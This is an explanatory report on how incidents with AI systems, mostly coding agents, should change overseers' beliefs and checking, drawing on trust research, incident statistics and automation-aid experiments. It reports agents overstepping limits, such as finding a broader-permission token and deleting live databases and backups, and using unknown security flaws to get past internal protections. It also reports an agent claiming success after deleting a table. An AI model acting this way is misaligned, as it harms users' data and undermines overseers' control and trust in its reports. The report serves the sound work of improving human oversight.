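# How incidents with deployed AI systems change what their human overseers believe

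## What overseers believe about an AI system and how an incident reaches them

Organisations that give AI systems consequential work usually keep an overseer, a person who can check what the system does. A radiologist looks again at a scan that software has marked as clear, and a software engineer approves or refuses the commands that a coding agent (a program that writes code and carries out tasks on a computer by itself) generates. How well overseers do this depends a good deal on what they believe about the system, especially about when they can leave it alone. They form these beliefs mostly when nothing is going wrong. An incident, meaning an event in which an AI system in use caused harm or acted outside what its overseers intended, is a chance to correct a mistaken belief.

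An engineer might work with a coding agent for eight months and approve several thousand of its requests without trouble. Then one afternoon, while clearing out a test environment, the agent asks to run a command. The engineer approves it, and the command deletes a table of customer records from the live database. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that something close to this happened to the engineer Alexey Grigorev.

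It is unclear what the engineer should now believe. The agent may be less reliable than it seemed, or it may be reliable at everything except deletion. The fault may lie mainly with whoever gave a test task access to live records. Or the engineer may have judged the risk about right and been unlucky. These explanations call for different responses, from reading every request to changing one permission and otherwise carrying on as before.

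### Belief, trust and reliance

Researchers describe the engineer's position with a handful of terms, several of them older than modern AI.

| Term | Meaning | In the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | A person who monitors, approves or can stop what an AI system does | The engineer, who must approve each command |
| Mental model | An overseer's beliefs about what a system can do, where it fails and why | "It edits files well and gets confused by old settings" |
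| Trust | The attitude that a system will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain | The engineer feels easy about letting the agent work over lunch |
| Reliance | Acting on a system's output or leaving it unchecked | The engineer approves a command without reading it |
| Calibration | The match between how reliable a person believes a system to be and how reliable it is, overall and for each kind of task | The engineer expects one deletion in a hundred to go wrong, and one in a hundred does |
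| Complacency | Checking a system less than its real failure rate warrants | The engineer skims deletion commands although one in five is wrong |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system gave no warning of it | The agent reports success, and the engineer overlooks the missing table |
| Commission error | Following a system's advice when the advice is wrong | The agent recommends deleting a "duplicate" table, and the engineer agrees |

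Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust, an attitude based on beliefs, from reliance, a behaviour that trust guides but doesn't fully determine. Workload, lack of time and self-confidence also affect reliance. For example, an engineer can distrust an agent and still approve its requests because a deadline is near.

People can rely too heavily on an automated aid even while underestimating its reliability, as an experiment that Skitka, in *Automation*, reported to NASA in the 1990s shows. Eighty students worked at a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six, while students with it missed 2.44. The aided students also followed the aid on 3.92 of six occasions when its instructions contradicted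 gauges they knew to be accurate. Yet they estimated its reliability at about 81%, when the true figure was 94%. They still scored better than the unaided students over all 100 events. Students at a simulator have little to lose, so the gap between belief and behaviour may not be the same size for an engineer handling customers' records.

Many studies nonetheless treat trust and reliance as interchangeable. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. Such counts cannot show whether an incident changed what anyone believes about the AI.

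Whether overseers are complacent depends on how often the system actually fails, so a high approval rate alone does not prove complacency. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That may be reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless. A seeded test, in which someone deliberately places a known failure in an overseer's workload, gives better evidence. Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, but each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic published the results to argue for replacing human approval with an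 automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may well look harder when the data is theirs. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Right on average, wrong about where

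Suppose the agent carries out 1,000 actions, of which 950 are edits to code and 50 are commands that change stored data. It gets every edit right and ten of the data commands wrong. The engineer correctly believes that 1% of actions go wrong, but applies that figure to every type of action, when the failure rate for data commands is 20%. If the engineer has time to check 50 actions closely, a random sample will include half a failure on average, while checking the 50 data commands will cover all ten failures.

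The first engineer lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that varies with what each part or mode of a system can do. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) express a similar idea through the error boundary, which separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong. The overseer's mental model is then a guess at where that boundary lies, and each failure the overseer observes is evidence of its location.

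People can misread the evidence about when an AI system fails. Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Workers earned four cents for accepting a correct judgement, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for overriding Marvin. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. After an early loss, this worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. The worker then learned to override on blue, made another mistake on a red one, and only then realised that colour was irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues call a belief like the worker's first one over-fitted, because it misses cases where the system fails. If the worker had overridden Marvin on every small shape, the belief would have been over-generalised. Players improved with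 practice on average, but they got feedback after every round, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter. Engineers get fewer clues about when a system fails, and the conditions under which it fails are far messier.

Developers who check an agent's code carefully do not always check its actions as closely. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reading code carefully does not protect against a deletion that never appears in the code.

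### From the event to changed checking

The deletion changes what an overseer does only if six steps follow. Someone has to notice the failure, someone has to explain it, and someone has to write a report. An overseer then has to read the report, change their belief, and change their checking as a result. Even if each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the rest, all six would happen only about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

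Information about a failure can be lost at the event itself, because many failures do no harm. If the deleted table had been an unused copy, the same command would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but by chance did not. The agent would have made the same mistake, but the engineer might have learned nothing from it.

An AI system's failures can be hard to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced silent defects, meaning code that passed the available checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants failed to resolve 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five. These were short laboratory tasks with mostly intermediate programmers, and more proficient participants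 did better. When overseers don't notice a failure, they don't know an incident has happened, and they count the work as another success.

Whoever notices an incident must then work out why it happened, and much of what an agent does is hidden from view. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that they understood agents mainly through visible traces such as changed files and logs. In the survey, 73% rated their understanding as full, yet 62.6% expressed doubt about whether agents were really doing what they claimed. Someone relying on visible traces may learn that the agent ran the wrong command without finding the condition that triggered it.

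An incident report, meaning any written account of an incident, can omit the condition that led to the failure even when someone has found it. A post-mortem is an incident report by the organisation responsible. When a coding agent deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS in April 2026, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributed the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task. Techzine, drawing on the company's founder, described a credentials problem that the agent tried to fix on its own, using an access token with much broader permissions than its purpose required. Only readers of this longer account would know to check the permissions on their own tokens. Readers also need the exposure count, the number of occasions on which the failure could have occurred, because one deletion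 in 50 commands is a much higher failure rate than one in 50,000.

People also have to read the reports. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46 developers did not know of any security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents.

An overseer who learns of an incident may still not change their belief about the AI. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people, across 7,200 trials, learned whether an AI's answer had been right and then rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials the rating did not change. Some of this is sensible, since a person who expected the AI to be right and saw that it was has little to revise. People may also have rounded their answers, which would hide small changes. But participants who never changed their rating ended further from the AI's true accuracy than those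 who did.

People may change their beliefs about a system without changing how much they check it, and sometimes they are right to. In the Marvin game, accepting is the better choice whenever the chance p that Marvin is right exceeds 80%, because 4p is then greater than 16(1 − p). A player whose estimate falls from 99% to 90% should therefore go on accepting. Wu and colleagues' finding is harder to excuse. Of the 147 developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A single survey cannot show what these developers did before they heard, so it cannot establish that the news made them careless.

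Better checking may also fade quickly. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Eleven tasks from six people is thin evidence, but it is a reason to ask how long after an incident researchers measured the overseer's behaviour.

### Who has to learn from it

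An engineer who was overseeing the system when the incident happened doesn't need the report. They saw the command, know the task, and have at least a rough idea of how many similar commands went well before. But all this knowledge comes from one project and one memorable incident.

Colleagues in the same organisation often use the same agent with the same permissions, so the lesson of an incident may apply to them with little change, and they can ask questions about it. But they may hear either evidence or just opinion. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation study, distinguishes between learning from a neighbour's observed outcomes and moving towards a neighbour's current belief. In the second case, a well-connected person with a biased view passes the bias on directly. A colleague can check a report such as "It deleted the table after the test credentials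 expired", but not a remark such as "I wouldn't trust that thing". A simulation can show that this difference matters in principle, but not how often people in real offices pass on opinion rather than evidence.

Overseers elsewhere have only the written account, and must judge whether their own agent, permissions and tasks resemble those in it. Lee and See's review suggests that second-hand experience shapes trust to the degree that people can connect it to their own system. For example, an engineer at another firm might be right to change nothing if their agent cannot reach a live database.

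### Too little change and too much

After an incident, an overseer can change their belief too little or too much. If the belief stays where it was, or moves in the right direction by less than the evidence warrants (called conservative updating), the habits that let the deletion through continue. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, in which users reject otherwise accurate systems after a single visible failure. An engineer who goes back to doing everything by hand avoids the agent's mistakes but loses its help. Recognizing either mistake requires some idea of how large a change was warranted, which depends on the record before the incident as well as on the incident.

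Both can occur in the same person. After the deletion, the engineer may read every code edit twice but still approve data commands at a glance, and a measure of average trust would not show this. Teaching people where a system fails can go wrong in a similar way. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues in which an exercise meant to expose a model's weaknesses reduced people's reliance on it overall but did not make them better at judging when to rely on it.

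Several kinds of evidence bear on these mistakes. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the system's failure rate, so they can tell whether a participant changed too much or too little, but participants rarely have much at stake. Experiments with written reports separate the effect of reading about a failure from that of watching one. Surveys and usage records cover real overseers at work, but usually the failure rate is unknown and there is no way to tell what people would have done without the incident. Case reports describe the causes of single events in detail, but the organisation responsible has often written them. Trials of training and feedback can compare overseers who received help with those who did not, if someone then measures what the overseers check.

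## How far one incident should change a belief

How far the engineer's belief should move depends on how much evidence stood behind it. The usual way to work this out treats an existing belief as a stock of past cases. Suppose the engineer thinks the agent gets a task right with probability p₀, and holds that belief with the weight of S past cases. After c further successes and f failures, the belief should be

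(S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Statisticians call this the Beta–Bernoulli model. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that participants changed their beliefs about half as much as the model prescribes. An engineer who starts at 95% with S = 20 has the equivalent of 19 successes and one failure. One more failure makes it 19 successes out of 21, or 90.5%. With S = 200, the same failure makes it 190 out of 201, or 94.5%. So two engineers can read the same report and correctly change their beliefs by very different amounts.

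Overseers rarely know their own S, but they can work it out by asking what they would believe after one failure. In the experiment that Biswas and colleagues later reanalysed, participants said before each task what they would believe after a single right or wrong answer, and the researchers worked backwards from those answers. If a belief would fall from p₀ to p₁ after one failure, then S = p₁/(p₀ − p₁). Someone who would go from 95% to 90% has an S of 18, while someone who would go from 95% to 50% has an S of about 1, which means they are treating everything they have seen so far as worth about one case.

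S should reflect how much evidence the overseer has, though, and confidence is a poor guide to that. Eight months of approvals are little evidence if the engineer never looked at what the commands did. By the same formula, bringing the belief back to where it was after one failure takes p₀/(1 − p₀) successes, whatever S is. That is 19 successes for a belief of 95%, and 999 for one of 99.9%.

### The kind of task matters more than the average

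Suppose the agent has now done 5,000 tasks. In 20 of them another system rejected its credential (the password or token that lets it in), and in one of those 20 it found a different token and deleted a table. It did everything else correctly.

A common starting point is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely before any data come in. It has the same effect as adding one imagined success and one imagined failure to the data, so after f failures in n tasks, the estimated failure rate is (f + 1)/(n + 2). One failure in all 5,000 tasks gives 2/5,002, or 0.04%. The same failure among the 20 tasks with a rejected credential gives 2/22, or 9.1%. An engineer who updates only the overall rate will correctly conclude that it has barely changed, and will keep approving tasks with rejected credentials, the one kind that needs attention.

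The 9.1% estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 24%. The textbook margin of error would be worse here, since it gives a range from minus 5% to 15%, and a rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows in simulations that the textbook method usually understates uncertainty when a test has few items. The paper recommends the uniform-prior calculation as one replacement, and separate estimates for each sub-task.

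The uniform prior is also too pessimistic for an agent with a good record, because it starts from an expected failure rate of 50%. An engineer who instead started at 1%, and gave that prior the weight of 20 cases, would end at 3%. That is still 75 times the overall figure, so changing the prior changes the estimate but not the conclusion about where to look.

Anyone can describe a failed task so narrowly that it becomes one failure in one attempt ("rejected credential, on a Thursday, in the billing system"). The engineer needs a reason to think that the rejected credential mattered and the day did not. A log that shows the agent searching for another token straight after the rejection provides one, and experiments that vary the condition provide a better one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents built on 16 models wrote across a boundary in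 an average of 0.5% of plain runs and 24.5% of runs where the task contained a boundary to respect. Plain runs offer few chances to cross a boundary, so a long record of them is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it meets one.

The engineer's average is also a poor guide for other people using the same agent. If one in ten of a colleague's tasks involves a rejected credential, the colleague should expect nearly 1% of all tasks to fail this way, more than 20 times the engineer's rate.

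### When nobody counted the occasions

All of this relied on knowing that 20 credentials had been rejected. With 200 rejections the estimate would be 1%, and with 2,000 it would be 0.1%.

Public collections of incidents almost never include exposure counts. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities in *The Agent Incident Registry*, and say that these cannot yield failure rates. Among records in which a generative system acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those where a person had to approve actions. This gap doesn't show that approval prevents harm, because the approval group contained only one attack seen in the wild and one accident. Nearly all the rest were vulnerability disclosures and researchers' demonstrations, which seldom hurt anybody.

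The data on driverless cars are better but have some of the same problems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that US crash reports don't include the miles driven. California did collect miles along with "disengagements" from companies testing driverless cars. But mileage helps only if the miles are comparable, and the companies chose different roads and conditions, so their disengagement rates partly reflect those choices.

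A rise in recorded incidents can also be confusing, because it can come from more reporting, more use or more harm per use, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They suggest settling the question before counting, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The engineer might ask, "Among tasks in which a system rejected the agent's credential, in how many did the agent look for another, per month?" The paper also advises giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. The researchers' own search of a public database shows why one might need that rule. They looked for chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. For 2024 they found two matching entries, covering two cases. For 2025 they found 12 entries, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases,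 because some entries covered whole populations of users.

When no direct count is available, a proxy may be enough. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven for driverless cars and the popularity of open-source tools on GitHub for deepfakes. GitHub popularity is a very rough proxy for the number of deepfakes. An organisation that runs its own agents should be able to get a much better estimate by searching its logs for the triggering condition, if the logs are complete.

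### Failures that nobody caught

The number of failures can be wrong too. If the engineer's review catches one bad action in four, three known failures suggest a total of about twelve (3 ÷ 0.25), though any total from 4 to 32 is reasonably consistent with finding three. The formula then uses a value of f that is too low and a value of c that is too high.

A seeded test is the most direct way to measure a detection rate. A team that did as badly as the testers in Anthropic's seeded test would let through about six dangerous commands for each one it stopped. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues for measuring detection from end to end, including gaps in automated monitoring, monitor failures and reviewer failures. If monitors flag 80% of bad actions and reviewers recognise half of what reaches them, the organisation catches 40%, which it could not work out from either figure alone.

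Hospital data provide a rare measure of how much harm an incident system misses. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether hospitals had recorded harm events that inspectors at the US health department had already identified from an earlier review. Half were missing, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm. An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals captured 14%. The two reviews covered slightly different recording systems, so the difference between their figures is not a reliable measure of progress. But if a hospital's capture rate did rise from 14% to 50%, its reports would more than triple even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

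User complaints are a weak signal of failures in AI systems. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the conversations labelled as failures, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. At those rates, an organisation that waited for complaints would have about eight failures for every one it heard about.

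Detection also varies by kind of failure, so a single correction factor won't work for all of them. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), 19 of 36 public incidents triggered no monitoring alert, but all the infrastructure failures were detected by ordinary means, either immediately or after a delay. Even a collection of silent failures includes only those that someone eventually noticed, a limitation that *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) acknowledges in its own collection.

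Without a seeded test, the overlap between two imperfect searches gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 failures, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's failures, so the second's 10 are probably about half of the total, which makes 20. The lists hold 16 between them, so about four remain unfound. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied this method, known as capture–recapture, to exposure counts by comparing incomplete logs of agents' actions. In a live test, the estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs, out of 300 planned. The method fails when the records share a blind spot. In a simulation where two of the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the third could not show, the range contained the true number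 only 18.7% of the time, yet was barely wider than before. Two reviewers who both skim deletion commands would similarly underestimate how many failures remain.

### How bad as well as how often

The formula does not account for how bad a failure was. Suppose that reading a command costs $2 of the engineer's time and a deleted table costs $10,000. If reading always catches the problem, it is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 0.02%. The engineer's overall estimate was 0.04%, so reading every command is worthwhile. If reading catches only 13.6% of bad commands, as in Anthropic's test, the threshold rises to about 0.15%, and reading is worthwhile only for tasks with a rejected credential.

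An incident can justify more checking without changing the estimated failure rate if it shows that a failure could cost more than expected. Before the deletion, the engineer may have assumed that a backup would keep the cost of any mistake to $500. If the agent could delete the backup too, the estimated cost rises even though the probability of a mistake stays the same. Overseers who call such an incident "a one-in-a-million event" may be right about the frequency and still be checking too little.

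### Copies, near misses and replaced models

Many organisations run several copies of one model, and copies tend to fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two agents on the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906. With an error correlation of ρ, n answers are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1. That study tested small models estimating quantities, and the errors of agents doing varied work may be less correlated.

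Suppose an outage rejects the credentials of five copies of a model at once and all five delete something, while 19 other rejections pass without trouble. Under Laplace's rule, which adds one failure and one success to the counts, counting by task gives a failure rate of six in 26, or 23%, while counting the outage as a single occasion gives two in 22, or 9.1%. The lower figure is closer to how often such an occasion will end badly, but an estimate of harm should include the possibility that the next bad occasion again brings five deletions. Using different models only partly prevents shared failures. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) attributes most of the shared failure in its tests to some items being hard for every model, and in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs that different coding agents wrote in different languages still failed together. Because copies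 of a model can fail in the same way, an incident at another firm using the same model deserves more weight than an overseer might give it.

Near misses should also count towards f, however readers in experiments judge them. If one deletion in ten hits something that matters, an organisation that logs only harm will estimate the failure rate at a tenth of its true value. A failure stopped by a permission check is slightly different, because it is evidence against the agent but in favour of the check. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging failures caught before execution, to measure how often a system fails separately from how often a failure does harm. It notes that aviation has mature confidential reporting of such failures and that health-care AI has nothing as standardised.

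The model in the report may no longer exist. A simple remedy is to reduce S. An engineer who has 200 cases on the old version, and thinks each is worth a tenth of a case on the new one, should start with S = 20. One failure then moves a 95% belief to 90.5% instead of 94.5%. The engineer has to judge the tenth from how similar the versions are, since no formula supplies it. Incidents on the old version should be discounted by the same factor as its successes.

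Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, that skipping the discount is too optimistic even for someone certain that the new system is at least as reliable as the old one. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that the old version never failed and that it failed half the time. If the engineer assumes the same about the new version, ten straight successes from it all but rule out the second possibility and leave an expected failure rate of 0.05%. But if the update would have improved a bad version so that it fails one time in ten, the same ten successes leave an expected failure rate of 2.6%, because a version that bad often gets through ten tasks.

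Evidence about the kinds of failure AI systems have may stay useful longer than evidence about how often they fail. When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old queries, failures were much rarer than before, but the mix of kinds looked similar. The models gave only single replies to these old queries, so the finding may not hold for agents.

### Failures of a new kind

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still doubt that it matters much, because the worst failures may be ones that nobody has seen, and a rate for rejected credentials doesn't help with those. Hochstein (2026), a software reliability engineer, makes a similar case in the essay *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections, and argues that agents pursue goals in ways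 no colleague would and that more capable models will be harder to reason about.

One reply is that failures are less varied than they seem. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) collects three studies that sorted large numbers of language-model errors, about 300,000 in the largest, into between 8 and 20 categories. This is weak evidence, as the paper partly acknowledges, because people who classify errors tend to stop at a manageable number of categories, and the totals don't show how often a new kind of error appeared. An error such as using a previously unknown security flaw to finish a task could fit an existing category and still surprise overseers.

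An incident can show that an assumption was false, and the assumption usually covers more than the one failure. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that test tasks cannot reach live data, and thinks that if they can, 1% of them will damage it. The expected rate of damage is 0.1%. If a test task then deletes live data, the engineer knows that test tasks can reach it, and the expected rate rises tenfold to 1%. No number of later successes can restore the old belief, because the engineer now knows that the route exists. Closing that route would also prevent failures that nobody has thought of yet.

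In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate the lowest confidence in a driverless car's safety monitor that an assessor's stated beliefs allow. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the assessor hasn't ruled out that one of these types of failure practically never happens, and that type then occurs, no amount of failure-free driving restores the assessor's 95% confidence. An assessor with grounds to rule out that possibility could regain it, but after about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, would need about ten trillion more correct decisions. If the records omit the type of failure, this requirement looks a thousand times smaller. These are deliberately worst cases, and an ordinary overseer needn't be so strict, but they show that a count of failures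 that omits their type can mislead even a cautious reader.

Incidents can also expose assumptions built into tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. An attacker triggered the failure in every test, but 92 of the registry's records described failures with no attacker. So the sceptic is right that past incidents can't be used to estimate how often new kinds of failure will occur, but they are still reasons to change permissions, backups and tests, and those changes protect against some failures that no one can yet describe.

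### What a report has to contain

Only the organisation where the incident happened knows most of what a reader needs for these calculations. Salako and Muhammad propose logging, for each decision, the software version, the inputs, the operating conditions, what the system did and what it should have done. Kumar and colleagues mark a field as unknown when the source doesn't settle it, so that readers don't mistake missing information for good news. To let an engineer elsewhere update their beliefs correctly, a report on the deletion might contain the following.

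| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent did and what it should have done | It deleted the live customer table; it should have stopped and asked |
| The condition that set it off, with the evidence | A test system rejected its credential; the log shows it searching for another token straight afterwards |
| The exposure count for that condition | 20 rejected credentials in 5,000 tasks |
| Other failures and near misses under that condition | Reviewers reread the other 19 and found none |
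| How the failure came to light, and the detection rate | A customer complained; in the last seeded test, reviewers caught one planted deletion in four |
| The harm, and what limited it | Customers lost access for six hours; a backup on a separate server survived |
| How many copies were involved | One, although four others held the same token |
| Model version, permissions and settings, and any changes since | The model is the same; the token can no longer delete tables |
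| The assumption that proved false | "Test tasks cannot reach live data" |
| What remains unknown | Why the agent stopped and asked in the other 19 cases |

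## Experiments in which people watch an automated system fail

In a laboratory, researchers can choose when a system fails and observe how people respond. They also know the true failure rate and how many times the system was used, which accounts of real incidents almost never include. Some of the most useful experiments predate modern AI. They used automated alarms and diagnostic aids, and recorded both what participants checked and what they said they believed.

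### Learning about one kind of failure

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students look after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis with a list of repair steps. Students could check the alarm and the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They had two other small tasks to do at the same time.

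The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. One group got only this warning, and the aid handled all ten faults in their training correctly. For the other group, the aid stayed silent during two of the ten. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and an experimenter told them after each training unit how well they had done, so they knew about the misses.

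The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth, and handled the rest correctly.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned and exposed to two misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid showed no alarm | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
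| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Commission errors at the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The analysis covers only 23 students. The omission percentages match 8 out of 10 students against 2 out of 11 at the first missed alarm, and 2 out of 9 against 2 out of 11 at the second. The first gap is still larger than chance would plausibly produce. The experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether the warning helped, but most of the warned students still overlooked the first silent fault.

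The warned group's error rate then fell from 80% to 22.2% within three faults, apparently because they had now experienced a missed alarm themselves. The second missed alarm was probably no easier to spot than the first, since the exposed group did equally well on both. One failure during the work seems to have helped about as much as two during training.

None of this improved how students handled diagnoses, and their training largely explains why. Whenever the aid raised an alarm in training, its diagnosis was right. The exposed students therefore saw it miss two of ten faults but diagnose the other eight correctly. Those who judged the two functions separately had no new reason to doubt the diagnoses. Students can also learn to check for missed alarms without learning to check diagnoses, because the two kinds of checking happen at different times. Catching a missed alarm requires looking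 at readings while nothing seems wrong, whereas catching a wrong diagnosis requires comparing particular readings with a message on the screen.

Bahner and colleagues report the reverse pattern in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory. Students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often while the aid was silent.

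Bahner and colleagues regard such specific learning as desirable, and Lee and See recommend it under the name "functional specificity". It helps if the two functions fail independently, but it leaves people exposed when the failures have a common cause, as when a faulty sensor both suppresses an alarm and distorts a diagnosis. An engineer whose coding agent reported success after deleting a table might learn to look for missing tables and still accept the agent's explanation of how the table went missing. Learning is also not always this specific. Bahner and colleagues contrast their result with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust spread from one function of a system to others.

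### Trust recovers while checking persists

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, followed the effects of a single wrong diagnosis for up to two hours. They gave 88 engineering students a newer version of the same simulation, again with a warning that the aid was imperfect. For half the students, the aid made a wrong diagnosis at the start, then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before making a final mistake. For the other half, the schedule was the same but without the early failure.

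Students in the longer sessions rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. If the aid did not fail early, trust rose for most of the session and then dropped sharply after the final mistake. If it did fail early, trust fell immediately, was still low after five correct diagnoses, and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The second failure lowered trust less than the first had.

The students' trust recovered about as slowly as it should have. They needed 20 successes to make up for one failure, and by the updating formula, a person who starts out 95% confident needs 19 to return to the same belief. The comparison is loose because a trust rating isn't a probability.

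Students who experienced an early system failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, against 92.0% for the others. This gap lasted throughout the session even as trust returned, so a researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the failure's effect was wearing off.

When the aid made its final mistake, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen it fail earlier followed it (20.4%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%). Both had seen 20 correct diagnoses since the early failure, and none of the students who had seen only five made the error. The protective effect of seeing an early failure might fade, but two people are far too few to tell. Students who saw no early failure showed the opposite pattern, with six errors after five correct diagnoses and three after 20.

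Students did learn to catch wrong diagnoses after experiencing them, which they had not learned from missed alarms. About 74% of the students in the 2008 experiment followed the first wrong diagnosis they met, compared with 20.4% in 2010. The later students had to pass a test of manual fault-finding before taking part, which may account for some of the difference. Because the rates differed so much between two versions of one simulation, neither is a good estimate for another workplace.

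### Looking without seeing

Of the 11 students in the 2010 experiment who followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one reading they needed, but five had opened all of them. The simulation stopped as soon as students decided, and the researchers asked what they had seen. Four of the five could not report the readings correctly, including three who said the nitrogen flow was normal when the display had shown it to be much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly say why. Only four of the 77 students who caught the mistake had trouble recalling the readings.

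A separate experiment makes it less likely that people misremember a reading only because they have just accepted a diagnosis that implies it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested another 56 students, some of whom worked without an aid. Eighteen followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading that contradicted it. Students who caught the mistake spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual, which suggests that the contradiction never registered.

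Counts of clicks or opened files don't reliably show whether an incident has made overseers more careful, because these counts can rise while people pay no more attention to what they open. A log can show that an engineer opened the list of changes before approving a command, but finding out whether the engineer would have noticed a bad change requires a seeded test, in which one is planted deliberately.

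### Beliefs that move about half as far as expected

The students in these experiments gave no probabilities, so the results can't show whether their beliefs changed by the right amount. Biswas and colleagues did ask for probabilities, in an experiment with 240 US adults recruited online. Each participant worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures with a scripted AI assistant, which was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer.

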